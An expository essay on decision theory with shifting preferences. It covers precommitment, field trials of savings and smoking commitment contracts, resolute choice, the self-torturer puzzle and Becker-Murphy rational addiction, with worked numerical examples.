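Strotz thought it rational for people to bind themselves to a plan they would otherwise abandon. He believed that anyone certain of their future tastes and circumstances would prefer this, where possible, to the best plan they would follow without being bound. He took his own salary in twelve instalments a year instead of nine, although he could have used the interest from earlier payment. He expected people who bind themselves to regret it later, at least for a moment, because otherwise they would not have needed the constraint.

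Schelling (1982), in *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command*, explains how binding oneself in advance differs from ordinary planning. A traveller who expects to want to watch the late film usually asks for a hotel room with a television. Schelling sometimes asks for a room without one because he expects to want the film, and he would even pay extra to have the set disconnected. Both predict the same desire, but Schelling plans to keep himself from acting on it.

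### Removing, penalising and avoiding

*Self-command in practice, in policy, and in a theory of rational choice* (Schelling, 1984) lists a dozen or so tactics, most of which work in one of three ways. Some remove an option, as when a drinker gives a friend the car keys or a dieter orders lunch in advance. *Egonomics, or the art of self-management* (Schelling, 1978) mentions people who have had their jaws wired shut. If the potential addict arranges for someone to cut off the supply after the first trial, stopping is the only option left at the second node. As long as the arrangement holds, the potential addict doesn't need to predict how strong the craving will be.

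The option an agent removes can be many steps away. With the top step of the ten-step ladder removed, the sophisticated agent would climb to step 1 and choose to stop there. This would help the naive agent little, because it would climb to step 9.

Other tactics leave the option open but attach a penalty to it. Schelling suggests a smoker could promise $100 to a political candidate they despise for every cigarette smoked without a day's notice. At the second node, the potential addict values continuing at 7 and stopping at 4, so a penalty changes that choice only if it lowers the value of continuing by more than 3. A penalty that large is never incurred, because the person stops. With a penalty of 2, continuing is still worth 5, so the person becomes addicted and incurs the penalty too.

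A third approach is to avoid whatever causes the shift. Schelling recommends shopping for food right after breakfast, and staying away from coffee or alcohol if they make a cigarette irresistible. For a potential addict, this means never starting. Avoidance prevents the conflict between evaluations from arising, but the agent must know what triggers the shift and be able to keep away from it.

Removing or penalising an option leaves the conflict in place. Someone whose supply has been cut off gets the outcome they originally planned, but they still prefer *b* to *a* and would restore the supply if they could. They meet the formal condition for dynamic consistency in the altered tree because stopping is now their only option and so is trivially the best.

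### What binding is worth

If cutting off the supply costs *k*, the potential addict gets *a* at a net value of 10 − *k*. This is better than the sophisticated person's outcome *c*, worth 6, if *k* is below 4, and better than the naive person's outcome *b*, worth 0, if *k* is below 10.

But only an observer would calculate that second figure. Although naive people have the most to gain from binding themselves, they expect to stop without help, so they compare 10 with 10 − *k* and never ask to be bound.

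Many people are somewhere in between. Suppose someone believes they will continue with probability *q* once they have started. They then value starting unbound at 10(1 − *q*) and never starting at 6, so they will give up at most 10*q* or 4, whichever is smaller, to bind themselves. At *q* = 0.2 the limit is 2, even if they are in fact certain to continue.

The device may also fail because the person finds another supply. If this happens with probability *r*, binding is worth 10(1 − *r*) − *k*, which is better than never starting only if *k* is below 4 − 10*r*. If *k* is 1, the device must fail less than 30% of the time.

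Blocking the way up from step 1 of the ladder gives the agent −0.04. Without the block, the sophisticated agent gets −0.64 on a ten-step ladder, so it should accept a loss of up to 0.60 to have the block in place. On a nine-step ladder it should accept no loss, because it would stop on step 1 anyway.

An agent that binds itself in advance pays to have fewer options. One might compare this payment to a loss in a money pump, since an agent that could simply stop would get the same outcome for free.

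### Corruption or discovery

Strotz asked why people don't bind themselves more often. He answered that they are unsure of their future tastes and opportunities, and will make sacrifices to keep their options open.

The later preference for *b* could be an improvement, though the calculations so far have treated it as a mistake. This is hard to imagine with addiction, so suppose instead that *a* is taking a few piano lessons and then stopping, *b* is devoting one's life to music, and *c* is never starting. Before the lessons, the person thinks a life of music would be a waste. If they are right, the later preference is a corruption and *b* is worth 0. If the lessons let them appreciate something they could not before, the preference is a discovery and *b* is worth 12.

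Let *p* be the chance that it is a discovery. The person will prefer *b* after starting in either case, so having that preference does not tell them which has happened. If they leave themselves free, they will end up with *b*, and the expected value is

12*p* + 0(1 − *p*) = 12*p*.

If binding themselves to stop lowers the person's payoff by 1, they get 10 − 1 = 9, assuming *a* is worth 10 either way. Binding is better than starting unbound, which is worth 12*p*, when *p* is below 0.75. It is always better than never starting, which is worth 6. If binding lowered the payoff by 5, they would get only 5. They would then do better to never start if *p* is below 0.5 and to start unbound if it is above.

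The threshold of 0.75 is high because stopping is nearly as good as a discovery, while a corruption loses everything. If a discovery were worth 30, binding at a loss of 1 would be better only when *p* was below 0.3. The calculation also assumes that *b* has a real value independent of both the earlier and the later ranking, and it is not obvious what would determine it.

Some of Schelling's examples suggest how *p* might vary. He describes a man freezing to death in the woods who feels drowsy and warm and wants to be left alone. Few people would take that wish for a discovery. But someone who binds themselves to an exercise programme may find it boring and be right to regret it. Sometimes the earlier resolve is the unhealthy one, as when a girl with anorexia has trained herself not to eat.

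A binding that a person can undo in the right circumstances is worth more than one they can't. Suppose a friend could tell corruption from discovery and would release the person only after a discovery. If *p* is the probability of a discovery, this arrangement would be worth 10 + 2*p* before costs, compared with 10 for an irrevocable one. Schelling's rule about a day's notice helps separate passing urges from settled changes of mind without a friend's judgement, because an urge may fade within the day and a settled change will not. The rule cannot distinguish corruption from discovery when both last for years.

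Strotz pointed out that people can also bind themselves out of impatience. People who buy on credit commit their later selves to paying for something they want now. Precommitment favours the preferences a person has when they bind themselves, whether or not those are better than their later ones.

### Commitment contracts in the field

Ashraf, Karlan and Yin (2006), in *Tying Odysseus to the Mast*, tested a savings account that restricted withdrawals. Clients of a rural bank in the Philippines could not withdraw their money until a date or balance they had chosen, except in an emergency. The account paid the same interest as an ordinary one. The researchers randomly assigned clients to an offer of this account, a visit that encouraged saving without offering the account, or a control group. Of the 710 clients offered the account, 202 (28%) accepted.

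After a year, clients who received the offer had increased their savings at the bank by 411 pesos (about $8) more than the control group, a difference equal to about 80% of their initial savings. This average includes the majority who declined the offer. It excludes savings held elsewhere, so clients may have just moved some of the money to the bank. Compared with clients who received only the encouraging visit, those who received the offer increased their savings by an average of 288 pesos more, a difference that was not statistically significant, although they were more likely to have increased their savings at all.

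The lock stopped clients from withdrawing money but didn't make them deposit any. Half the accounts never received anything beyond the opening deposit, and only six of the 62 clients who had chosen a target balance reached it within the year. Those who did save seem to have had few regrets. When 110 of the accounts locked until a chosen date matured, the holders of all but one left their money in and renewed, though inertia may explain part of that.

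Ashraf and colleagues also looked for signs that clients were protecting themselves from a predictable change of mind. They asked people to choose between 200 pesos now and 300 in a month, and then between the same sums in six and seven months. Women who were impatient only about the nearer choice were about 16 percentage points more likely to open the account. The difference among men was small and not significant. Strack and Taubinsky showed that such reversals can have other causes, but careless answers would not explain why these women wanted to restrict access to their savings.

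The same bank later offered smokers a contract with a penalty. *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is* (Giné, Karlan and Zinman, 2010) evaluated it. Smokers paid money into an account for six months and then took a urine test for nicotine. Those who passed got their money back, and those who failed lost it to charity. Eleven per cent of smokers offered the contract signed up, staking an average of 550 pesos, roughly what they would have spent on cigarettes over the six months.

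Smokers who were offered the contract were about 3 percentage points more likely than the control group to pass the test at six months. In a surprise test at twelve months, when no money was at stake, the difference was between 3.4 and 5.7 points, depending on how the researchers accounted for people who did not take the test. Giné and colleagues suggest that the contract helped some people form a lasting habit. If so, being bound for a time may have changed what they later wanted as well as what they did.

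But 66% of those who signed failed the six-month test. Some of them said they had smoked less, so the contract may still have helped them. The trial also doesn't show how much the money mattered. J-PAL's *CARES Commitment Savings for Smoking Cessation in the Philippines*, a summary from a research network that evaluates anti-poverty programmes, notes that frequent visits from deposit collectors may account for some of the effect.

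John (2018), in *When Commitment Fails*, offers an explanation for why so many people sign contracts they do not keep. In a simplified version of the model with invented figures, someone earns 100 pesos in each of two weeks and wants an item that costs 160 and is worth 200 to them, so they must save 60 in the first week. When that week comes, they weight anything in the second week by only 0.4. Saving is then worth 40 + 0.4 × 200 = 120 and spending everything is worth 100 + 0.4 × 100 = 140, so they need a penalty of at least 20 pesos to make them save.

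If they know this, they will set the penalty at 20 and buy the item. If they think the weight will be 0.5, they will set the penalty at 10, fail to save, and lose the 10 pesos. If they expect a weight of 0.6 or more, they will see no need for a contract. In this model, the people who get hurt know that they have a problem but underestimate it. People who know that their problem is severe may also decline a contract, because a penalty big enough to work would be too risky if illness or lost income kept them from saving.

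John tested the idea with 913 people near two branches of another Philippine bank. Everyone received help with a savings plan. Half could open a deposit account, which bound them to regular deposits with a self-chosen penalty that went to charity. A quarter could open a locked account, which restricted withdrawals like the one Ashraf and colleagues had tested. Take-up was 27% for the deposit account and 42% for the locked account. By the goal date each person had set, those offered the deposit account had saved an average of 429 pesos more than the control group, and those offered the locked account had saved an average of 148 pesos more.

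55% of people who took the deposit contract defaulted and lost between 150 and 300 pesos, about a day's wage. Most clients either stopped right after the opening deposit or completed the whole plan. John argues that this pattern fits a mistaken choice of contract better than a run of bad luck, which would have interrupted more plans partway through. People who seemed most aware of their inconsistency were less likely to sign up, but those who did set higher penalties and defaulted less, as the model predicts. The evidence for the mechanism is indirect, because John inferred awareness from survey answers about temptation and choices over time.

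Failures on this scale are common. *Do You Know Your Future Self?* (Branch and Mosenkis, 2022) discusses John's review of similar studies, in which often more than half of those who adopted a commitment did not follow through. In one of these studies, only 20% of people who bet on losing weight won.

Raising the minimum penalty might help, but only if the increase is large enough. In the invented example, a minimum of 20 pesos would make the overconfident person save, while a minimum of 15 would just increase their loss from 10 pesos to 15. Higher penalties would also hurt people who miss a payment because of an emergency.

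One exception in the review concerned data-entry workers in India, who could set themselves a daily target and receive half pay if they missed it. They chose these contracts 36% of the time and met their targets 97% of the time. According to Branch and Mosenkis, the workers seem to have set targets they could already reach and used the contract to stop themselves from going home early.

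## Keeping to a plan judged best at the start

If the potential addict could stop after the first trial simply because they had decided to, they would get the full value of *a* and not need a device that might fail. McClennen argued in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990) that rational people can sometimes do this, by letting their initial judgement settle their later choices.

McClennen developed resolute choice mainly in reply to Hammond's argument for expected utility. His examples therefore concern lotteries, and the agents in them want the same things throughout. Only part of his reasoning applies to agents whose preferences shift.

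### Which condition to give up

McClennen split Hammond's premises into separate conditions to ask which a rational agent might drop. Lotito states these conditions in terms of acceptable plans, meaning plans the agent is prepared to choose by whatever standard it uses.

- *Simple reduction* covers trees in which the agent makes one choice at the outset and chance does the rest. The agent must judge each plan by its prospect, which consists of the possible outcomes and their probabilities.
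- *Agreement between the two ways of choosing* compares picking a whole plan outright with choosing step by step. Imagine a machine that will carry out whichever plan the agent selects. The agent must find the same plans acceptable with the machine as without it.
- *Separability* requires the agent, at any node, to accept the same courses of action as it would if the tree began there.
- *Dynamic consistency* requires the courses of action the agent accepts at a later node to be exactly what remains there of the plans it accepted at the start.

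Simple reduction and agreement together give plan reduction, under which a plan is acceptable exactly when its prospect is, however many choices it involves.

Let *D*(*n*) be the continuations from node *n* of the plans the agent accepted at the start. Let *A*(*n*) be the courses of action it accepts on reaching *n*, and *N*(*n*) those it would accept if the tree began at *n*. Separability requires *A*(*n*) = *N*(*n*). Dynamic consistency requires *A*(*n*) = *D*(*n*) whenever a plan accepted at the start leads to *n*.

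Given the machine, the potential addict would pick "start, then stop". By agreement, that plan must also be the acceptable one without the machine, so *D*(*n*) at the second node contains only stopping. But if the tree began at the second node, the person would continue, so *N*(*n*) contains only continuing. *A*(*n*) cannot equal both, so the person must violate at least one condition.

| Way of choosing | Condition given up | Outcome |
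|---|---|---|
| Naive | dynamic consistency | *b* |
| Sophisticated | agreement between the two ways of choosing | *c* |
| Resolute | separability | *a* |

The sophisticated person would choose *a* with the machine but *c* without it. They first discard any plan with a step they would later refuse, then judge the remaining plans by their prospects. The resolute person chooses *a* either way, but at the second node they do something they would not do if they arrived there without a plan.

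A tree that begins at the second node must still contain someone who has taken the drug, since taking it produced the craving. Separability requires that person to ignore the earlier plan and the lost option *c*, but not the craving. McClennen's version of dynamic consistency concerns what the agent is prepared to choose, so the resolute person can satisfy it while still valuing stopping at 4 and continuing at 7. Their evaluations remain inconsistent in the sense defined at the beginning.

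Some agents can easily give up separability. In *Justifying Rational Choice*, Verbeek describes a woman who wants to keep her greatest possible regret small. She can take lottery B at once, or decline it and then choose between A and C. The payoffs depend on which of three events occurs, and she has no idea how likely each one is.

| Lottery | Event 1 | Event 2 | Event 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $5 | $2 | $10 |
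| B | $10 | $5 | $1 |
| C | $0 | $10 | $4 |

Her regret is the difference between what she gets and the most she could have got in the same event. With all three lotteries available, her greatest possible regret is $8 for A, $9 for B and $10 for C, so she plans to give up B and choose A. Once B is gone, A's greatest possible regret is still $8, but C's falls to $6 because B's $10 in event 1 no longer counts. She now prefers C, which she originally ranked last.

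Her ranking flips only if she ignores the option she gave up. Someone who dislikes having missed a better payoff has an obvious reason to keep counting B. If she does, the figures stay at $8 and $10 and she chooses A as planned. The potential addict has no such reason, because remembering that they could have refused the drug doesn't make them want it less.

### The argument from results

McClennen's case for giving up separability is pragmatic. The resolute person does best by the potential addict's initial ranking, because they don't pay to restrict their options and don't have to forgo the first trial. McClennen argues that an agent who can choose resolutely has no reason to accept a worse outcome.

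In one of Lotito's examples, an agent is first offered a gamble that pays $2,401 with a 34% chance and $1 otherwise. If it declines, it has a 66% chance of getting nothing and a 34% chance of reaching a second choice, between a sure $2,400 and a gamble that pays $2,500 with probability 33/34. The agent prefers the sure $2,400 to that gamble, but it also prefers a 33% chance of $2,500 to a 34% chance of $2,400. This pair of preferences is common and violates the independence axiom.

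The naive agent declines the first offer because it plans to gamble, but takes the sure $2,400 if it reaches the second choice. This gives it a 34% chance of $2,400 overall, which pays $1 less in every outcome than the offer it declined. The sophisticated agent foresees this and accepts the first offer. The resolute agent declines it and gambles if it gets the chance, so it has the 33% chance of $2,500 that it wanted most at the start.

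The economist Mark Machina proposed a similar solution. According to Lotito, Machina held that a risk the agent has run and survived still matters afterwards. An agent that thinks this way gambles at the second choice because it still sees the gamble as part of a 33% chance of $2,500.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the argument rests on a view McClennen shares with the philosopher David Gauthier, that rationality consists in following the method of deliberation that best serves one's concerns. They hold that this method will sometimes require an act that, considered alone, doesn't serve those concerns best. McClennen also rejects the idea that a failure to follow through is just another fact to plan around. The chapter *McClennen on Resolute Choice* quotes him as calling weakness of will a "sign of imperfect rationality".

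The philosopher David Velleman objects that choosing a method of deliberation because it brings success already assumes a view about how to choose. Verbeek thinks McClennen's side can answer this charge of circularity, but he agrees that success does not prove a method rational. A rational choice can turn out badly, just as a rational belief can be false. That comparison has less force for the potential addict, whose decision tree has no chance events. Success is harder to define, because the resolute person does best only when judged by the evaluation they had before starting.

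### An arrangement between earlier and later selves

McClennen described an agent's resolute choice as "a cooperative arrangement between his present self and his relevant future selves" (quoted in Jaffray, 2013, *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty*). He did not think the earlier self should always get its way. There must be no alternative that makes one of the selves better off without making another worse off. *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume II* explains that, on this view, the later self has an incentive to honour the earlier resolve when resolute choice is the best result for both.

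On the ten-step ladder, both selves gain if the agent resolutely climbs to step 1 and stops, instead of staying on step 0. The value rises from −0.64 to −0.04 judged from step 0, and from −3.24 to −0.64 judged from step 1.

The later self is still tempted to climb to step 2. It benefits from an earlier self's trust that it would stop, but it would benefit even more by breaking that trust. McClennen's answer is another way of giving up separability, because it requires the later self to compare the arrangement with what would have happened without it, as well as with what it can do now.

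For the potential addict, the test depends on how the person ranks *c* after starting. Hammond's example does not specify this ranking because *c* is no longer reachable by then. Suppose the later self values *c* at 2.

| Outcome | Earlier self | Later self |
|---|---|---|
| *a*: try the drug, then stop | 10 | 4 |
| *b*: become addicted | 0 | 7 |
| *c*: never start | 6 | 2 |

Both selves then prefer *a* to *c*, so the arrangement improves on sophisticated choice from either standpoint. If the later self valued *c* at 5, the arrangement would leave it worse off, because it would rather the person had never started than be made to stop. But it is unclear how much the later self's comparison matters, since a person who never starts never becomes the later self.

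Whatever the value of *c*, the arrangement gives the later self 3 less than continuing would. No outcome is better for both selves than *a*, and none is better for both than *b*, so optimality for the two selves together gives no reason to prefer either outcome. The earlier self might offer a reward worth more than 3 to the later self, but that would make stopping more attractive, as precommitment does, so the person would no longer need to be resolute.

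McClennen's argument therefore does not establish that the addict should stop. According to Verbeek, McClennen would call an outcome best only if the earlier and later selves agreed on it, and the addict's two selves don't. Verbeek thinks resolute choice can be rational without such agreement, but then it needs some other defence. One possible defence is that the earlier self has authority over the later one, but resolute choice would then no longer be an arrangement for mutual benefit. If the later self does not accept that authority, starting leads to *b*, and the person at the first node should refuse the drug.

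### How much a later self must accept

Jaffray turned the idea of cooperation into a procedure for selecting a plan. He was concerned with agents who depart from expected utility. If such agents simply look ahead, they may choose a dominated plan, one that another available plan would beat whatever happens.

His example uses an urn that holds 30 red balls and 60 others, which are black or yellow in unknown proportions. A coin will be tossed and a ball drawn. Before the toss, the agent can take a bet that pays $1 for certain, plus $100 if the result is heads and black or tails and yellow (the small sums are filled in for illustration). Or it can wait for the toss. After heads, it can then choose between a bet that pays $100 if the ball is red and one that pays $2 for certain, plus $100 if the ball is black. After tails, it has the same choice with yellow in place of black.

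If the agent waits and bets on black after heads and yellow after tails, it always gets $1 more than it would from the immediate bet. But the agent dislikes unknown probabilities, so it knows that after the toss it would choose red, which has a known chance of one in three. It therefore values waiting at no more than a one-in-three chance of $100. The immediate bet also has an overall chance of one in three and pays an extra $1, so the agent takes it and loses a dollar it could have had for certain.

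Jaffray's procedure first assigns several different sets of probabilities to the possible events. For each set, it finds the plan with the highest average payoff using backward induction, which is reliable for averages. As long as every event has a nonzero probability, such a plan cannot be dominated. The procedure then discards every branch that none of these plans uses. In the urn example, this step removes the immediate bet.

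The second stage uses the agent's actual preferences. Starting from the last choices, the self at each node picks its favourite among the remaining courses of action. The self one step earlier then chooses, by its own evaluation, among the complete plans from the first stage that contain one of these favourites. If it chooses a plan that suits one later self but not another, both must follow it. Repeating this back to the start always yields an undominated plan.

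In this version, later selves influence which plans an earlier self considers but cannot refuse the one it picks. Jaffray thought it unrealistic to expect unlimited cooperation, so he added a tolerance. Each self accepts a plan only if the plan's value is within a fixed amount of the value of the best course of action it knows it could get its successors to follow. A plan is unavailable if it would require any later self to give up more than that amount. The procedure fails if every plan from the first stage is unavailable.

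The tolerance rule works well on the ladder. Stopping on step 1 gives the agent −0.64, while climbing once more and then stopping would give it −0.04, so it must give up 0.60 to stop on step 1. If every self will give up that much, the agent climbs to step 1 and stops. If the most they will give up is less than that, it stays on step 0, as a sophisticated agent would. With enough tolerance, the agent finishes on step 1 whether the ladder has nine steps or ten, so its first choice no longer depends on the top step.

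The same rule makes *a* available to the potential addict only if the later self will give up 3. But Jaffray assumed that all the selves measure outcomes on the same scale, which makes a common tolerance meaningful. The addict's two selves have different scales, so it is not clear that a loss of 3 to one is smaller than a gain of 10 to the other. Jaffray also suggests that the selves should cooperate because they share some interests and cannot hide their intentions from one another, but the potential addict's later self may share very few interests with the earlier one.

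### When no plan is best

Resolute choice also requires a plan to keep to, and some agents have no best plan. The philosopher Warren Quinn described a man who wears a device that passes an electric current through his body, with settings numbered from 0 to 1,000. Each week he may go up one setting and receive $10,000, but he can never permanently go back down. He cannot feel the difference between neighbouring settings, but the highest ones are excruciating.

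At every setting below the top, Quinn's self-torturer prefers to go up one more. Yet he would rather be at 0 with no money than at the top setting of 1,000 with $10 million. His preferences form a cycle, but they do not shift, since he would rank any two settings the same way in any week.

Looking ahead may not help much. Suppose, unrealistically, that he would accept a rise of up to 99 settings from any point but would rather stay put than go up by 100 or more. From any setting above 900 he would go on to 1,000, so he would stop at 900 to avoid a rise of 100. By the same reasoning he would stop at 800, at 700 and so on down to 0, so he would never start. If the dial ended at 999, he would go up to 99 and collect $990,000.

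Some philosophers deny that the self-torturer's preferences are rational. Budolfson (2024) sets out their reply in *Rationality, Choice Theory, Self-Torture, and Coherence*. Each further $10,000 means less to someone who is already rich, while the pain keeps growing, so at some setting another $10,000 is no longer worth the extra pain. For example, suppose the value of stopping at setting *n* is 20√*n* − *n*, where the first term represents the money and the second the pain. This value rises from 0 to a peak of 100 at setting 100, where a rational person would stop, then falls to 0 at setting 400 and about −368 at setting 1,000.

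This removes the circle, but it also means that someone at setting 100 who received a single offer of $10,000 to go up once, with no more offers to follow, would have to refuse. Accepting would leave them only 0.0025 worse off on the invented scale, and they could not feel the difference in pain. Budolfson grants that accepting might seem reasonable even to someone who knows where the peak is.

Tenenbaum and Raffman's *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* adds a case with no peak. Suppose each cigarette carries the same small, independent chance of causing cancer and gives the same pleasure. If the chance were 1 in 10,000, 1,000 cigarettes would carry a risk of about 10%, and 50,000 a risk of over 99%. Every choice is the same trade, so under standard theory, a smoker who isn't exactly indifferent should either always smoke or never smoke. Tenenbaum and Raffman think it can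 also be reasonable to smoke a few and quit.

### Plans and expected regret

Michael Bratman, a philosopher who studies intention, offers a way for the self-torturer to stop even though no stopping point is best. In his planning theory, people rely on plans to organise their lives, so they have a standing reason to keep to a plan unless something is wrong with it. Abraham may adopt either of his options, but this standing reason means he should not change course at the foot of the mountain just because the other option is still permissible.

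Because the self-torturer comes to prefer going beyond any setting he has planned to stop at, Bratman adds a no-regret condition. An agent may rationally keep to its plan against its present preference if it reasonably expects that it would later regret abandoning the plan but not keeping to it. Suppose the self-torturer reaches setting 25, where he planned to stop with $250,000. Bratman thinks the self-torturer can reasonably expect that if he went on, he would slide all the way to 1,000 and regret it.

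Tenenbaum and Raffman question that prediction. A rational person knows that the top setting is unacceptable and so has good reason to expect to stop before it. If he goes on to setting 26 and stops there, he has another $10,000 and feels no different, so it is hard to see what he did wrong. Bratman answers that if the man abandons his original decision, he has little reason to think he will keep to a later one. That is true of the naive climber, who makes a new plan at every step and never keeps it, but not of someone who often goes slightly too far and then stops.

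Budolfson argues that fixing the setting in advance is difficult in practice. Nobody starting at 0 knows what years with that much pain and money are like, so they cannot tell whether 15 or 150 would be sensible. He notes that the no-regret condition suits this uncertainty better than a rule against revising plans, because someone who finds the pain milder than expected can move the stopping point without later regret.

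The no-regret condition gives less protection when preferences shift, because it supports resisting a passing temptation but not resisting a lasting change. The self-torturer regrets reaching 1,000 because he still has the preferences he started with. The naive climber who reaches step 10 has an ideal height of 10.8, so no step on the ladder would suit it better, and it regrets nothing. An addict who still prefers *b* years later will not regret continuing either, and might have regretted stopping. After Pettigrew's half hour on social media, by contrast, his original ranking returns at 1.31 and he will then wish he had logged off.

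According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Bratman's more recent work moves away from the idea that rational people act against their current preferences. He now suggests that when rationality calls for keeping to a plan, it may also put pressure on the person to change those preferences.

### Enough departures from the locally best act

Tenenbaum and Raffman's account does not rely on a plan. It starts from goals that take many small acts to achieve, none of them decisive. Someone writing a book must spend many hours on it, but could skip any particular hour and still finish. Considered alone, many afternoons would be better spent reading the newspaper, but someone who reasoned this way every time would never finish the book.

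A goal such as finishing a book requires only that a person do enough over the whole period to achieve it. It also permits them to work on the book at many moments when something else would be better. They don't have to do so on any given occasion, as long as they do so often enough. Someone can therefore be irrational over a year without doing anything irrational on any particular day.

The self-torturer has two goals of this kind: making a good amount of money and living without much pain. He must not refuse every offer or accept every offer, because either would defeat one of these goals. He may stop at any setting in between that serves both goals acceptably, whether or not he planned to stop there. If he receives only one offer, accepting it does not threaten a life without much pain, so he is not permitted to refuse and should take the money.

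This avoids Bratman's doubtful prediction, but it leaves the agent with little guidance. If the two goals conflict, Tenenbaum and Raffman say only that he must revise at least one of them, and they don't claim there is always a correct way to do so. They reply that people manage without a rule. Someone who takes a break from an urgent memo to browse the web usually stops in time, although one more second of browsing would never have made the difference. This reply accurately describes people who stop in time, but it doesn't help those who don't.

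Tenenbaum and Raffman's view fits the ladder case better than the case of the potential addict. An agent that wants throughout its climb to avoid ending up too high may stop on any low step, even though it would rather go one higher. The potential addict faces one decisive choice, at the second node. Tenenbaum and Raffman discuss a similar case in which someone who means to buy milk on the way home passes six shops and must stop at the seventh. The potential addict must stop taking the drug at the second node if they still have the goal of staying healthy, because no later choice will do instead. If they have lost that goal along with their earlier ranking, they are no longer required to stop.

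## Treating the shifting preferences as one stable preference

Binding oneself, keeping to a plan and looking ahead are all ways of coping with preferences that change. Some economists doubt that they do change. In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, Stigler and Becker (1977) proposed that tastes are stable over time and similar from person to person, so there is no more point in arguing over them than over the Rocky Mountains. When someone starts to behave differently, Stigler and Becker look for a change in incomes or prices, including implicit prices that no seller charges.

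One of Stigler and Becker's examples is a person who wants more good music the more of it they hear. In their account, the person wants music appreciation, which they produce from time and skill. Listening builds up the skill, a form of what Stigler and Becker call consumption capital, so the same amount of appreciation takes less time to produce. The person then consumes more of it, just as they might buy more of a good whose price fell.

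Heroin works the other way, because each dose reduces the euphoria that later doses produce. Suppose a dose yields 10 units of euphoria at first and only 5 after regular use. A user who then settles for 8 units of euphoria instead of 10 needs 1.6 doses instead of one. The user takes more heroin and gets less euphoria, although their taste for euphoria has not changed.

Stigler and Becker treated stable tastes as a claim about the world that cannot be proved directly and should be judged by how much behaviour it explains. That test means little if someone can always find a hidden cost to explain a change, so the claim needs models that also rule out some behaviour.

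### One objective for a whole life

Becker and Murphy (1988), in *A Theory of Rational Addiction*, supplied such a model. Enjoyment at time *t* depends on ordinary goods *y*, the addictive good *c*, and a stock *S* that past consumption has built up:

*u*(*t*) = *u*[*y*(*t*), *c*(*t*), *S*(*t*)].

The stock grows with use and wears off at a rate δ:

d*S*/d*t* = *c*(*t*) − δ*S*(*t*).

The full model also lets people spend money to run the stock down faster. Within their budget, they choose a plan for a life of length *T* that maximises

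*U*(0) = ∫₀ᵀ e^(−σ*t*) *u*[*y*(*t*), *c*(*t*), *S*(*t*)] d*t*,

where σ is a constant rate of discounting. In a harmful addiction, a larger stock reduces later enjoyment or earnings, and the person counts this loss as part of the drug's price.

To see why this person never abandons the plan, split the integral at some later date *t*:

*U*(0) = (value of everything up to *t*) + e^(−σ*t*) *U*(*t*).

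Here *U*(*t*) is the value of the rest of the person's life, counted from *t*. At time *t*, the first term is fixed and the multiplier e^(−σ*t*) is the same for every continuation, so the continuation that maximises *U*(*t*) also maximises *U*(0). The past still influences the choice through *S*(*t*), but the original plan allowed for that. The argument requires σ to be constant, as does Strotz's result on discounting.

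A two-period example with invented numbers shows how such a plan can look like a change of taste. A person decides how much to drink in each period. Drinking *c* with a stock *S* is worth

*c*(10 + 0.5*S*) − 0.5*c*² − 9*S*.

The stock, *S*, is zero in the first period and equals first-period drinking in the second. The person does not discount the second period. The best amount to drink in the second period is 10 + 0.5*S*, so each first-period drink raises it by half a drink. Taking this into account, the person does best to have 8 drinks in the first period and 14 in the second.

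| Drinks in each period | Value of first period | Value of second period | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8, then 14 | 48 | 26 | 74 |
| 10, then 15 | 50 | 22.5 | 72.5 |
| 8, then 8 | 48 | 8 | 56 |
| 0, then 10 | 0 | 50 | 50 |

An observer sees the person's drinking rise from 8 drinks to 14. Eight drinks were worth 48 at first but would be worth only 8 later. Becker and Murphy call the first effect reinforcement and the second tolerance, and researchers usually find both in harmful addictions. But the person planned from the beginning to increase to 14. Someone who ignored the future would have 10 drinks and then 15.

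In the full model, more consumption now leads to more later when

(σ + 2δ)α_cS > −α_SS.

The term α_cS measures how much the stock increases the benefit of a little more consumption, and −α_SS measures how quickly the harm from the stock accelerates. Impatient people, with a high σ, are therefore more prone to harmful addictions. If the effect is strong enough, consumption that starts above a tipping point keeps rising, while consumption that starts below it falls to zero. Becker and Murphy use this to explain why people tend to smoke either heavily or not at all, and why addicts quit strong addictions abruptly.

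Their idea of rationality requires only a consistent plan, so a person with a very high σ can satisfy it while giving almost no weight to what the drug will do to them.

### When dependence on the past is consistent

The drinker stays on course because one ranking of complete histories governs both periods. This holds more generally. Let *hq* be the complete history in which context *h* is followed by the course of action *q*. Leaving chance aside, an agent is dynamically consistent in every tree it might face exactly when there is a single ranking *V* of complete histories such that

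*u*(*q*, *h*) ≥ *u*(*r*, *h*) if and only if *V*(*hq*) ≥ *V*(*hr*)

for every context *h* and all courses of action *q* and *r* that could be open there.

Suppose the condition holds, and the best plan at the start leads to *h* and then *r*. If the agent preferred *q* on reaching *h*, then *hq* would rank above *hr*, and a plan containing *q* would have been better from the start. Now suppose the condition fails. The agent's evaluation at the start is a ranking of complete histories, so at some *h* the agent must rank some *q* and *r* differently from how it ranked *hq* and *hr* at the start. A tree that leads to *h* and offers only *q* and *r* will produce a conflict.

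In 1973, Blackorby and colleagues proved the equivalent result for a consumer with three periods, which Selden and Wei cite. Once first-period consumption is fixed, the consumer must rank all divisions of the remaining goods the same way in both of the first two periods. Under this condition, the past may affect what an agent wants to any degree, as long as the agent would have agreed with those wants beforehand.

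The potential addict fails the condition because no single *V* can rank "start, then stop" both above and below "start, then continue". Describing the outcomes in more detail doesn't help, because they already include withdrawal and ill health. Anyone who thinks the potential addict has stable preferences must say that Hammond misdescribed one of the two rankings.

### Counting risks already borne

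An agent may also care about what could have happened in a chance event. Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, defended agents who depart from expected utility, arguing that risks they have already borne still matter.

Suppose an agent had a probability *p* of reaching a node and would otherwise have received the lottery *r*. On Machina's view, it should judge each option *q* at that node by

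*V*(*pq* + (1 − *p*)*r*),

which is the value it gave at the start to the whole plan containing *q*. Its choice at the node then always matches its best plan, so an agent with the usual Allais preferences can keep both of its plans.

Gustafsson retells Machina's best-known example, which adapts a case from the economist Peter Diamond. A mother has a treat that she can't divide and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She doesn't mind which child gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than pick one herself. The coin lands heads, which means Abigail wins. If the mother considered only what could still happen, she would be back where she started and would want to toss again after every toss. If she also counts the risk Benjamin has already borne, she gives Abigail the treat.

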